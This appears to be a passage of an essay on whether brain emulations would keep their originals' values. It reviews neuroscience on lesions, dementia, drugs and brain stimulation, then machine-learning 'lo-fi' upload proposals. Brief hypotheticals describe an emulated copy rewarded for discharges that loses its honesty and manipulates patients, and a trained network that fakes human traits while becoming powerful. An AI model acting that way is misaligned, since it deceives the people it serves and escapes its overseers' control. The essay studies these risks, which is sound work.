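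The largest study is a randomised trial that compared three levels of cooling in 251 patients. Surgeons kept some blood flowing to the brain throughout, so the trial provides little evidence about electrical silence. But the American College of Cardiology's *Cognitive Effects During Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (2023) reports that average cognitive scores had barely changed in any group four weeks after surgery, even though scans showed lost grey matter, a thinner cortex and weaker connections between some regions. This matters for emulation because the patients' brains had evidently tolerated a small loss spread over a wide area without much effect on thinking.

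None of these studies measured values. Percy asked about memory, work and daily life. A husband would probably notice if his wife came home indifferent to their children, and no such reports stand out. But he could easily miss a shift in how she weighed honesty against kindness.

The surgical evidence suggests that an emulation's builders need not capture a brain in the middle of a thought. Anna's copy could start from rest, as Anna herself would after an operation. But surgery stops only neural activity and leaves the patient's receptors, hormones and gene activity in place. An emulation would have these only as far as its builders had recorded or modelled them.

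### Small injuries that change moral judgement

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. People with damage there often keep their intelligence but lose much of their capacity for guilt, shame and compassion. Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six such patients in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). All had suffered damage on both sides of the brain as adults, four from burst arteries and two from surgery to remove tumours. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143 and averaged about 106. A psychologist who did not know the study's purpose rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, based on interviews and reports from their families.

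The researchers gave the same 50 hypothetical choices to these patients, to 12 healthy people, and to 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Eighteen choices had no moral content. Eleven involved harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway railway car away from five people and towards one. The other 21 involved a more emotionally repellent act, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the car. The three groups answered similarly on the first two kinds, but the ventromedial patients were more willing to choose the repellent act.

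Eight of the 21 repellent choices were easy, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Every ventromedial patient refused these, as did nearly everyone else. The difference came entirely from the 13 hard cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. In those cases, the ventromedial patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other patients. If a healthy person would agree to 40% of such actions, odds 4.7 times as high would mean agreeing to about 76%. Six patients are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern was the same in all 13 cases.

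Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still knew the usual rules, such as not harming people and saving more lives where possible. When both rules favored the same choice, knowing them was enough to decide. When the rules conflicted, a healthy person's horror at the act would count against it, but the patients felt little horror. If Anna had such an injury, her stated principles would survive, but the drives behind some of her choices would not. A copy of her with the equivalent fault could explain her ethics perfectly and refuse to do anything obviously wrong, yet be more willing than Anna to hurt one patient to help several others.

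In an earlier experiment, ventromedial patients were more likely than others to turn down unfair offers of money, even though refusing left them with nothing. They apparently could not control their anger, so they are not simply cold. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, they also give too little weight to intentions, so they judge attempted and accidental harms mainly by the result.

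Damage elsewhere in the brain can shift moral judgement the other way. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested people with damage to both sides of the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. These patients approved of harming one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and their skin showed stronger signs of emotional arousal as they decided. This suggests that a poor copy of the hippocampus, which matters to emulation builders mainly as a store of memories, could also affect a person's moral judgement.

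Some of this evidence is inconsistent. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* cites studies in which patients with head injuries were no more willing to harm one person to help many, although they gave less mature reasons for their answers. All of these tests used imaginary dilemmas. Being more willing to sacrifice one person for five is not necessarily a moral defect, since some philosophers recommend it, and it would count against an emulation only if the person it was copied from didn't share that willingness.

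### Dementia and crime

Frontotemporal dementia destroys the frontal and temporal lobes over several years. In its behavioural form, people often lose their tact, self-control and concern for others while their memory is still fairly good. In several studies cited in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, they were also more willing than healthy people to endorse harming one person to save many, as the ventromedial patients were.

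Behavioural frontotemporal dementia can also change how people act. In *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (2015), Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues searched the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in San Francisco for crimes that began during the illness. They found such crimes in 64 of 171 people with behavioural frontotemporal dementia (37%), compared with 42 of 545 people with Alzheimer's disease (8%). Alzheimer's usually impairs memory first, so a person can lose much of what most people would call their mind and still behave decently. Relatives are also more likely to say that a patient has become someone else when the patient's morals change than when their memory fails.

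Many of the offences were minor, such as shoplifting, traffic violations and urinating in public. Some may reflect lost restraint rather than new values. A woman who steals chocolate because she can no longer control the impulse might still believe that stealing is wrong, which would matter in deciding whether to blame her. But an emulation with a similar loss of restraint and access to a company's computers could do harm even if it kept the original person's values.

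Broken connections may do as much harm as dead cells. A bundle of fibres called the uncinate fasciculus joins the front of the temporal lobe, including the amygdala, to the underside of the frontal lobe. *Frontotemporal networks and behavioral symptoms in primary progressive aphasia* cites evidence that in behavioural frontotemporal dementia, the worse the damage to this bundle, the more severe the apathy, impulsiveness, hoarding and inappropriate sexual behaviour. *Forensic neuropathology* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 17 people with brain injuries linked to crime, which found disconnections in the same bundle on the right side. A damaged stack of brain slices would interrupt long bundles like this one, so a scan could contain nearly every cell in both regions and still lose the link between them.

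Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, tried to explain why injuries in different parts of the brain can have similar effects. They collected 17 published cases in which a previously law-abiding person began to commit crimes after a brain injury. The injuries were in the middle and underside of the frontal lobes and in various parts of both temporal lobes, and no single region was damaged in every case. The researchers then used brain scans of healthy people to find which regions are normally active at the same time as each injured spot. All 17 spots were linked to one network, which included regions involved in moral judgement, weighing rewards, and working out what other people are thinking. Another 23 cases, in which the timing of the injury was less certain, gave a similar result.

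If Darby is right, builders cannot protect a person's morals by scanning one region with special care, because an error anywhere in the network might disturb the rest. But Darby's method, lesion network mapping, is now in dispute. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, point out that it has produced very similar networks for conditions as different as addiction, psychosis and epilepsy. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that they believe the method's mathematics produces this similarity, because every study draws its networks from the same kind of map of the healthy brain. Michael Fox, who helped to invent the method and worked on the crime study, replies that researchers can solve this problem by checking each network against injuries that cause other symptoms.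 Darby's team did compare their network with four other syndromes. Van den Heuvel doubts that such checks fix the underlying problem, and a neuroscientist outside both groups thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two views.

A newer study used more checks and got a less clear result. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 people who became aggressive or irritable after an injury with 716 cases in which injuries had caused other problems. The 61 cases fell into two groups with different networks. Fourteen had injuries linked to a region involved in motivation. The other 47, including 25 people who had committed crimes, had injuries linked to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The study isn't fully independent of earlier work on injury and crime, which had already included 29 of its patients.

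Even if the network maps turn out to be wrong, the patients' scans still show that the injuries are scattered. But an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre on Darby's study noted that doctors tend to write up an injury when a crime follows it and not when nothing happens. Only a small fraction of people with an injury in any of these places ever break the law. Fox said in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) that nobody yet knew how well the network predicts behaviour. Injuries of this kind clearly can change a person's morals, but the published cases don't show how often they do.

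### Drugs that change what people want

A person's wants can change without any neurons dying. *The origins of evil* reanalysed the 17 injuries from Darby's study and found that the affected network resembled maps of where the brain has certain proteins that respond to serotonin or recycle it. The match is only suggestive, because the injuries shared little with one another. Drugs offer a more direct test, because they change the brain's chemistry without changing its wiring.

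Parkinson's disease kills neurons that make dopamine. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which activate some dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported the largest survey, the DOMINION study, in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010). They assessed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada and found at least one of these compulsions in 13.6%. The rate was 17.1% among patients taking an agonist and 6.9% among the rest. About 5% of all patients had a gambling problem and 5.7% bought compulsively.

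A single survey can't prove that the drugs caused the behaviour, since doctors may give agonists to patients who differ in other ways. But doctors have often seen the behaviour fade after they reduce the dose, which is hard to explain if the drugs weren't causing it. Many of these patients hate what they are doing. A man who is gambling away his pension may still want, on reflection, to leave it to his children. So a chemical change can alter what someone craves and chooses without much changing his considered judgement, and the two then conflict.

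About five in six patients on an agonist had none of these problems, so people evidently differ in how much of this kind of change they can tolerate. The same error in the dopamine system might leave one emulated person unaffected and make another a compulsive gambler.

A single pill can have subtler effects on healthy people. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, paid volunteers to make 172 choices weighing money for themselves against electric shocks. The shocks would go to the volunteer in half the choices and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. They were mildly painful, and the experimenters carried out only one choice, picked at random at the end. In one experiment, 89 people took either a placebo or citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin. In another, 86 people took either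 a placebo or levodopa.

The researchers described each person's choices with a short formula. Leaving aside a correction for people's greater dislike of losses, it is

**value of an offer = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks**

κ (kappa) measures aversion to causing harm. At 0, a person will accept any number of shocks for a little more money. A person is indifferent to an offer when the money per shock equals κ ÷ (1 − κ), so the money needed to accept a shock rises without limit as κ approaches 1. Each person has one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger. Using these values, the full model correctly predicted about 85% of choices.

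On a placebo, people were slightly kinder to the stranger than to themselves. In the citalopram experiment, they wanted 35 pence to accept a shock and 44 pence to give the stranger one. Citalopram raised these prices to 60 and 73 pence, so people gave the stranger about 35 fewer shocks over the session. Levodopa did not significantly change either price considered separately, but it removed the extra consideration for the stranger, who received about ten more shocks. This effect is less certain than citalopram's because it only just reached statistical significance. Levodopa also reduced people's tendency to take longer over choices that affected the stranger.

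Everyone in the citalopram group took the same 30-milligram dose, so lighter people got more of the drug for their weight, and they became more averse to harm than heavier people did. That makes it more likely that the drug caused the change. Neither drug altered how much pain people could stand or how impulsively they responded. Neither drug produced a statistically significant change on any of 16 measures of mood after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

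If people's moral choices can shift this far without a clear change in how they feel, an emulation might not notice a shift in its own. Suppose its builders set the strength of its serotonin receptors a little too low. The copy would not feel drugged, because it would never have known anything else. It could truthfully say that it minded hurting strangers, but it would mind somewhat less than Anna, and the difference would appear only when somebody offered it enough money to hurt one.

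### Switching a preference on and off

Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send regular electrical pulses into a small region of the brain, sometimes changes people's tastes. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) described a 59-year-old man whose nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, was stimulated to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had been a mild fan of the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. Some months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, was deeply moved, and began listening to almost nothing else. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

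This case involves only one man's preference for one singer, but the reversal makes it better evidence than most case reports. His memories, wiring and upbringing were the same whether the current was on or off, so the current must have been helping to sustain the preference.

Researchers disagree about whether deep brain stimulation (DBS) often changes personality. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), Schüpbach and colleagues followed 29 patients for up to two years. Their movement improved greatly, but many had trouble with their marriages, their work and their sense of who they were. Ethicists have since written a great deal about stimulation as a threat to identity. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles for the evidence behind these worries and concluded, in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, that most rested on speculation and a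 few individual cases. They did not deny that some patients change, and they called for better ways to measure such changes.

The sceptics seem right that nobody knows how often this happens. After the operation, doctors usually reduce a Parkinson's patient's dopamine drugs, which can change behaviour by itself. The disease also keeps progressing. And someone who can walk and drive again after ten years of dependence may have good reasons to want a different life. When a wife says her husband has changed, she could be describing the effects of any of these.

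### Does location matter more than quantity?

These results may mean that values depend less on how much of a brain is lost than on which part or kind of thing is lost. The hemispherectomy patients lost far more tissue than Koenigs's six patients, and the volunteers who took citalopram lost none. Symmetry may partly explain the contrast between the two patient groups. Most brain structures come in pairs, so a person who loses one hemisphere still has an amygdala and a ventromedial prefrontal cortex on the other side. Koenigs's patients had damage to both members of a pair. An emulation without a hypothalamus or neuropeptides would likewise have no backup for what was missing.

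The two groups are hard to compare because researchers measured different things in them. The evidence for robustness comes almost entirely from tests of thinking and memory, which Koenigs's ventromedial patients would also have passed. Their average verbal IQ was 108, slightly higher than the verbal score of Kliemann's hemispherectomy patients. Nobody in these studies asked the hemispherectomy patients about smothering a baby, or gave the heart patients a choice between money and a stranger's pain, so nobody knows whether their values survived as well as their thinking and memory did.

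Selection exaggerates the contrast further, because it sets the best results of one kind of damage against the worst results of another. Caltech's *Patients Missing One Brain Hemisphere Show Surprisingly Intact Neural Connections* quotes one of Kliemann's colleagues describing the patients as people with "optimal outcomes", whereas Darby's cases were published because they went wrong. The dementia records and the DOMINION survey are fairer, since they include everyone at the clinics. They still support the idea that the location and kind of damage matter. Both Alzheimer's and frontotemporal dementia destroy a lot of tissue, but crime was nearly five times as common among people with frontotemporal dementia.

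So the pattern is probably real, though weaker than the famous cases suggest. The damage that matters is also not confined to a single spot. The injuries linked to crime were widely scattered, damage to the hippocampus also altered moral judgement, and neuromodulators act on much of the brain at once. Builders may therefore be unable to preserve a person's values by copying only a small set of parts carefully.

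### Where patients stop resembling emulations

A patient typically has one fault in a brain that otherwise works, and the rest of the brain immediately starts adapting by strengthening surviving connections and learning new habits. An emulation could adapt in this way only if it had the right rules for learning. Even then, adaptation might not restore the original values. The hemispherectomy patients' rewired brains support good language and reasoning, but the patients may not have the values they would otherwise have had.

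An emulation's faults would also be everywhere from its first moment. Whether that is better or worse than a local injury depends on whether the errors are random or all point the same way. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 equally strong inputs, and the scan misjudges each by about 20%, too high or too low at random. Most of the errors cancel, and the total is off by only about 20% ÷ √1,000, or 0.6%. Now suppose the scan makes every input just 5% too weak. The total is 5% too weak, however many inputs there are. (Random errors cancel less well when excitation and inhibition nearly balance, because the whole error then falls on the small difference between them.)

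Random mistakes in an emulation's wiring may therefore resemble the small, scattered losses of tissue after heart surgery, which barely affected average test scores. A mistake in how strongly every receptor of one type responds would be more like a drug that never wears off. If so, the volunteers on citalopram are a better guide to what could go wrong than the patients with half a brain.

Some people live with diffuse chemical disturbance for years. Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012), in *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, gave 50 dilemmas to 20 people dependent on alcohol and 20 healthy people of the same age, sex and education. Like the ventromedial patients, the alcohol-dependent group more readily endorsed harming one person to save others. This is the nearest match to an error that is mild, lasting and spread throughout the brain, but the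 study can't show whether drinking changed people's judgement or people who already judged this way were more likely to drink.

An early emulation would probably have slightly wrong receptors, broken fibres and missing hormones all at once, and no patient has that combination. Several small faults might offset one another or make one another worse, and studies of one fault at a time cannot show which. Unlike doctors, builders could adjust any receptor in the model without surgery or side effects elsewhere in a body. But a doctor usually lowers a dose because a patient's wife has noticed the gambling, and Anna's copy would likewise need someone who knew her well enough to notice that it minded a stranger's pain a little less than she did.

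## What if only the easiest parts are copied and machine learning fills the gaps?

The patients in those studies began with complete brains, whereas an emulation's builders would begin with nothing and add parts as they learned to model them. For years they might have working copies of only some parts of a human brain. They could have a useful machine long before they had a complete copy of Anna. That machine's values would depend on which parts they had copied and what they had put in place of the rest.

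### Why the cortex would probably come first

The cortex is fairly uniform, so a good model of one patch could be adjusted to work for many others. The structures beneath it are much more varied. Byrnes describes the steering system as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate the work would take centuries, and few people are trying to speed it up. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes explains that other researchers mainly want to know how reward signals change what a brain has learned, while he wants to know how the brain calculates those signals.

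Problem-solving is also easier to test than feeling. Builders can give an emulated cortex a logic puzzle and check its answer, but they have no correct answer for how annoyed Anna should be when a colleague turns up late for the third time in a week.

The best recordings of living brains also come mainly from the cortex, because it is on the outside. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on whether emulations could arrive in time to make AI safer, points out that two-photon microscopes can image single cells in living tissue, but only to a depth of about a millimetre. Other scanners reach the hypothalamus, but each measurement averages over thousands of neurons or more.

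Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, argues that copying the easiest parts first is bad for values. The structures beneath the cortex especially influence what people value, but they are so varied that modeling them accurately takes much more scientific work. Builders would also copy what they could and fill in the rest with whatever worked, so a process not aimed at preserving human values would determine many of the remaining details. Benson-Tilsen has told emulation researchers that the main reason to trust an emulated person is that it has whatever produces care, love, wisdom and reflection in people, and that an emulated cortex on its own would lack much of that.

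The argument about difficulty is persuasive, but it separates the cortex too sharply from the rest of the brain. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where damage changed patients' moral judgements, is part of the cortex. A good copy of Anna's cortex would therefore carry some of her moral judgement, but it would lack the signals that judgement normally works with, such as the jolt of horror people feel at certain acts.

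### What would a cortex do without its drives?

Nobody has run an emulated human cortex, so we have to infer the answer from what the cortex does in living people and what builders would probably do next.

An emulated cortex that received no signals from deeper parts of the brain might stay silent, or produce activity that never led to an action. A living cortex depends on the brainstem to keep it awake, and damage to the parts that do this can put a person in a coma. Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons beneath the cortex, makes it hard for people to start moving. An inactive emulation would be harmless, but its builders would add artificial signals until the cortex responded.

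An emulation without Anna's drives might run on habit. Her cortex spent decades learning under those drives, and much of what it learned could survive without them for a while. Her copy might greet patients by name, check their charts and tell them the truth because Anna always did. If the emulation were frozen, these habits would stay the same, but they would be a poor guide in situations Anna had never met, such as when the copy discovered that it could make a thousand copies of itself. If the emulation could learn, the habits would need something to sustain them. Anna keeps visiting her mother partly because she enjoys the visits and would feel guilty if she stopped, but her copy would feel neither enjoyment nor guilt.

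Or it might pursue whatever reward its builders gave it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes imagines that people who understood an emulation well enough to edit it could give it a cortex with ten times as many neurons and replace all its innate drives with a single drive to maximise a company's share price. A hospital might do something less extreme and reward Anna's copy for each patient it discharged. The copy would know everything Anna knows about calming frightened people and about which relatives give way under pressure. It might keep her habit of honesty at first, but if honesty slowed discharges, it would gradually lose that habit and learn to use her skill with people to discharge patients faster.

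A single project could go through all three stages. A silent cortex is useless and an emulation that acts only from habit is only a little better, so each failure would give the builders a reason to add more signals of their own. If they didn't know how the hypothalamus calculates rewards, they would have to substitute something they could measure.

### Patching small gaps

Even a team that meant to copy everything would have some gaps to fill. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Lisa Thiergart, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests scanning only part of the tissue and having an AI system generate the rest. Researchers could test whether the activity of the reconstructed tissue was statistically indistinguishable from recordings of real tissue, which would also show how much they needed to scan. Thiergart adds that the reconstruction might lack something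 important that doesn't show up in the recordings.

How much a gap matters depends on where it is. A reader of the discussion asked what would happen if slicing destroyed 1% of the tissue. Another replied that losing 1% of a brain's neurons would be enough to wipe out the thalamus, the relay station beneath the cortex, and leave the person effectively brain-dead, although a person could lose far more without noticing if the damage were thinly spread. Location also matters when machine learning fills the gap. Errors in a generated hypothalamus are much more likely to go unnoticed than errors in a generated patch of visual cortex surrounded by accurately copied neighbours, because so much of what the hypothalamus does is specific to it.

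A participant in the same discussion worried that researchers would adjust a model's settings endlessly. Biological models have so many settings that researchers can often make a wrong model fit the data very well, which hides the mistake. Suppose the copy of Anna is too calm because the model lacks a neuropeptide. An engineer who doesn't know this might strengthen some synapses until the copy reacts normally in every test. Because the model still lacks the neuropeptide, the copy might react abnormally in a situation the tests didn't cover.

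### Cannell's virtual mouse

Some researchers would make machine learning the main method instead of a repair tool. A group at a 2023 workshop on brain emulation, including the AI researcher Jacob Cannell and the writer Gwern Branwen, called this "lo-fi" uploading. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Cannell agrees with Byrnes that building a brain from its molecular details would be enormously complex, and concludes that builders should skip most of those details and aim directly for a system that does what the brain does.

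The method relies on *distillation*, in which engineers train one network to reproduce another system's outputs. Cannell assumes that a system's behaviour contains indirect information about the structure that produced it, so a network trained on enough varied behaviour will recover part of that structure. He thinks this already happens when engineers train networks on pictures captioned by people. The captions depend on how human vision works, so the networks partly distil human vision. On this view, the receptors at a synapse are far below the level of detail the builder needs to know.

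He would start with a mouse and proceed as follows:

1. Put cameras and sensors on the mouse and all over its enclosure, and record what it does. Foresight Institute's *Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads* (2023), a summary of the group's plan, proposes recording the animal's whole life.
2. Build a virtual copy of the enclosure and of the mouse's body. The simulation must be differentiable, which means that software can work out how a small change to any setting would alter the result.
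3. Put an artificial neural network in control of the virtual body, and adjust it until the virtual mouse behaves like the real one. Cannell would count a complete success as a functional upload.
4. Scan the brains of recorded mice, and train a second network to predict the settings of the first from a scan.
5. Combine the two, so that the system can infer a working model of an animal from whatever mixture of scans and recordings is available.

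Neuroscience would still help choose the network's general layout, and a better layout would reduce the compute needed for training. The group also hoped to scan only selected parts of the brain at high resolution.

The fourth step is the most interesting for value fidelity because it ties differences in behaviour to differences in brains. If the brains of nervous mice share a feature that a scan can detect, the second network might learn to recognise it. But it could learn only about differences in behaviour that the cameras had captured. A mouse that would abandon its young in a famine looks like any other if it never goes hungry. With people, the first step is also a serious obstacle. Almost nobody has a recording of their whole life, and Anna's most important choices may have lasted a few seconds and left no visible trace.

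*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) examines a similar plan for humans, which it calls embodied digital twins. Engineers would train a model on neural activity and behaviour, put it in a virtual body, and then fine-tune it in virtual environments. The hope is that an accurate twin would explore the world as safely as a person and generalise from experience as people do. Fine-tuning could undermine this, because the twin's behaviour would then depend partly on how the engineers define success in those environments.

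### Gwern's brain in modules

In *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, Gwern proposes using more biology. He wants to solve the problem of fragmented brain data. Recordings of single neurons come from mouse A, brain waves from mouse B and wiring from mouse C, and no method covers every region. His solution uses an AUNN, a type of network that takes an item's position in a dataset and predicts the item.

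Gwern would give each brain region its own module, which would learn to reproduce whatever data existed for that region, from any animal or person. The modules would exchange compact summaries of their activity, much as brain regions exchange signals. He would then train all the modules together on measurements of whole brains, adjusting the connections between them until their output matched the recorded brain waves, fMRI patterns (which show blood flow, a sign of brain activity), choices in experiments, and scores on personality and IQ tests. He admits to "furiously handwaving" about how this step would work.

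As scientists learned to simulate each region properly, they could replace its trained module with the simulation. The remaining modules would connect the simulated regions and stand in for regions that scientists could not yet simulate.

To copy a particular person, Gwern would first train the model on as many brains as possible, so that it learned what human brains have in common. He would then take overall measurements of the person and scan the regions where the model's predictions were least certain, continuing until the budget was spent. He expects each copy to need less scanning as the general model improves, because people differ from one another in fairly small ways. He also argues that identity survives large changes to most of the brain but is very sensitive to damage in certain regions, such as the prefrontal cortex.

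Swapping trained modules for copied ones makes this plan safer than a single network trained on behaviour, since the guessed part of the brain could shrink over time. But the easiest regions would be swapped first, and the hypothalamus might remain a trained module for decades. In the meantime, personality and IQ tests would do little to hold that module to Anna's values. A standard personality test yields five scores and an IQ test yields one, and six numbers cannot distinguish Anna from thousands of other people, let alone specify what she would do for her son. The general model would supply everything else, and it would assign the highest probability to what is typical.

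### How much would the recordings have to reveal?

The 2026 memo estimates that it would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or two petabytes, to describe the connections in one human brain. Suppose that cameras and microphones could extract 1,000 bits of information about Anna's brain every second for 80 years. That is probably generous, since most of what people do is easy to predict. The total would be

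**1,000 bits per second × 2.5 billion seconds = 2.5 × 10¹² bits**

or about one seven-thousandth of the memo's figure. Recordings of individual neurons would provide information far faster, but nobody can make them across a whole living human brain.

Gwern would answer that most of the two petabytes is the same in everyone or makes no difference. He suggests, without calculating it, that what makes a person unique might consist of a few million letters of DNA and "a few megabytes of personal history". At 1,000 bits per second, five megabytes would take about 11 hours to collect. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400 million, and no one knows where the correct figure lies between them. Even if Gwern is right about the quantity, the recordings would have to contain the relevant information. Eleven hours of Anna making tea and filling in forms would provide very little evidence of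 what she would do with power over other people.

Distillation could also come at the end of a project. The memo estimates that a detailed emulation running at human speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even if the emulation were perfect, its owners would have a strong reason to train a cheaper network to imitate it. They could record every simulated neuron, which would give them far more data than Cannell's cameras. The memo's author guesses that the cheaper network could learn to predict the next few seconds of a person's behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident that it could learn how someone's beliefs and memories develop over months or years. Learning that might require running the emulation for just as long, which would put a possibly conscious person through years of experience to generate data.

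A few seconds would cover most of Anna's habits and many of her reactions, but not judgements that take her weeks to reach, such as whether to give up meat.

### Why the human part might shrink

In 2026, Benson-Tilsen extended the earlier argument to every plan that fills gaps by training. Training works by improving a score, and it is much easier to score how useful a system is than how human or good it is. There are also many ways to make a half-finished brain more capable, and only a few of them match how human brains work. Each round of training is therefore likely to add something that did not come from a brain to the parts that did, making the system more competent but less human overall. Training the system to imitate people would help less than one might hope, because language models show that fairly accurate imitation is much easier to achieve than a mechanism that responds to new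 situations as people do.

Suppose there are 10,000 ways to fill in a missing region that let the emulation pass every test, and only ten of them also keep Anna's values. If training is equally likely to find any of the 10,000, the chance that it keeps her values is one in a thousand. More tests would improve the odds only if they ruled out fillings that change her values. A harder mathematics exam might cut the 10,000 to 5,000, but there is no reason to expect all ten to be among those left.

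The virtual fly that walked on a worm's wiring is an extreme case, because the trained network alone produced the walking. An emulated person with a large trained component could have the same fault, and it would be harder to spot because the component would have learned to sound like Anna.

davidad explains why a copied mechanism would be more trustworthy. Asked about training a large AI model to predict neural activity, he said it would be slightly better than training it on words, because neural activity is closer to whatever generates the words. But it could still go wrong in situations unlike those in its training data. He contrasts this with collecting data on the physical causes of everything the nervous system does. A builder who had those data could deduce how the brain would respond. The builder would not have to extrapolate from how it had responded before, so it would no longer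 matter how the AI model tends to generalise.

Someone who filmed a watch's date display from 2021 to 2023 would see February end on the 28th every year, and would probably predict the same for 2024, a leap year. By opening the case and tracing the gears, they could work out whether the watch allows for leap years. Anna has never controlled a thousand copies of herself or run at ten times human speed, so recordings of her would similarly leave out almost every important situation her emulation would face.

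Real projects would fall between the two methods. davidad's own plan includes a machine-learning team that would learn how to turn a scan into equations for the brain's activity. That is also extrapolation from data, but at a much smaller scale. Researchers can test a rule about one type of synapse thousands of times, across most of the conditions it will operate under, but they cannot do that with a rule about how Anna handles power. A trained component therefore seems safer the smaller it is and the more of its possible inputs researchers can test.

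### Is the easiest way to imitate a person to be one?

Thiergart feared that a network trained on neural activity might produce the right outputs by quite different means, and become powerful without being on anyone's side. Anders Sandberg, who took part in the same discussion, was more hopeful. He cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many traits is to have them. Anybody can fake patience for one meeting by staying quiet, but faking patience, humour, grief and loyalty for years, in front of people who know how these normally fit together, would take an enormous collection of tricks. A mind that really had the traits might be simpler, so training might produce it first.

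Sandberg also expected an emulation to fail in recognisably human ways, which people have long experience of noticing. Researchers could experiment on it to see whether its responses had the same kinds of causes as in a living brain. He thought a few more years of working out when language models only appear to understand something would help researchers design such tests.

In terms of the made-up example, Sandberg's reply is that training isn't equally likely to find each of the 10,000 fillings. If the rest of the brain is an accurate copy, it has adapted to a human hypothalamus, so a human hypothalamus may be the easiest thing to fit into the space. That is a good argument for trusting small patches in a mostly complete emulation, and Sandberg himself relied on the structure that a real scan would impose. The argument is much weaker for a network trained from scratch on video of a mouse,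 because no scanned structure limits what training can find.

It also depends on what the training requires. Someone who has to fake grief convincingly for years may find that the easiest way is to actually feel it. But if a project tests an emulation only on puzzles, conversation and work, the simplest way to pass is to leave grief out. The simulated twins in the survey research did well by giving average answers, because the surveys rarely required more individual ones.

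### Does brain data keep a model human?

The lo-fi plans assume that brain recordings will pull a model towards human ways of thinking more strongly than text does. Researchers have begun to test this with language models, mostly using fMRI.

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, came closest to testing values. They trained four language models on brain recordings of people reading short scenarios and rating how wrong each action was. The models had between 108 million and 864 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The project's online write-up, *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, explains the hope that brain data would add information about how people reach their answers, which might lead the models to favour human-like solutions.

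Training on the brain data didn't reliably improve the models' answers to everyday moral questions from a standard test called ETHICS. One model averaged 80.6% after training on both the test's practice questions and the brain data, compared with 79.0% after training on the questions alone, but scores varied widely from run to run. Another averaged 52.9% with the brain data and 64.1% without it. The models didn't become more like brains either. In the model that best predicted brain activity, the correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.271 before any of this training and between 0.237 and 0.273 afterwards. The models predicted activity in regions linked to moral reasoning no better than activity in visual regions, which the researchers had included as a control.

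The models were small and had little data, so this result is weak evidence about what a large project could achieve. Even success would have been only a first step. The recordings came from a group of people, so the models could have learned at most how people in general judge right and wrong. The multiple-choice test also measured stated judgements, not motives.

Brain data has proved more useful for language. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports training speech models to predict the brain responses of several people who had heard the same recordings. The models then predicted new people's responses well. Pooling the data reduced the amount needed from each person because it drew on patterns that everyone shared. That is encouraging for a generic human emulation, but pooling also tends to average away Anna's particular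 values.

Training can also raise a model's brain-similarity score without making the model much more like a brain. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained language models on 627 sentences while pushing their internal activity to resemble people's fMRI responses to the same sentences. Similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.34, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and noise in the recordings limited even a perfect model to about 0.54. But when Rahbar broke the link between sentences and recordings, for example by pairing each sentence with the wrong brain response, training still raised the score to 0.31, so most of the improvement did not depend on how brains respond to particular sentences.

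Part of the reason is mathematical. If researchers summarise the recordings with *k* numbers per sentence and use *n* sentences, shuffled recordings will match the originals with a score of about *k* ÷ *n*. Here that was 128 ÷ 627, or about 0.2, before any model was involved. The unshuffled recordings added 0.03 to 0.07, more than chance would explain, but the models did not improve at grammar, the ability that Rahbar tested.

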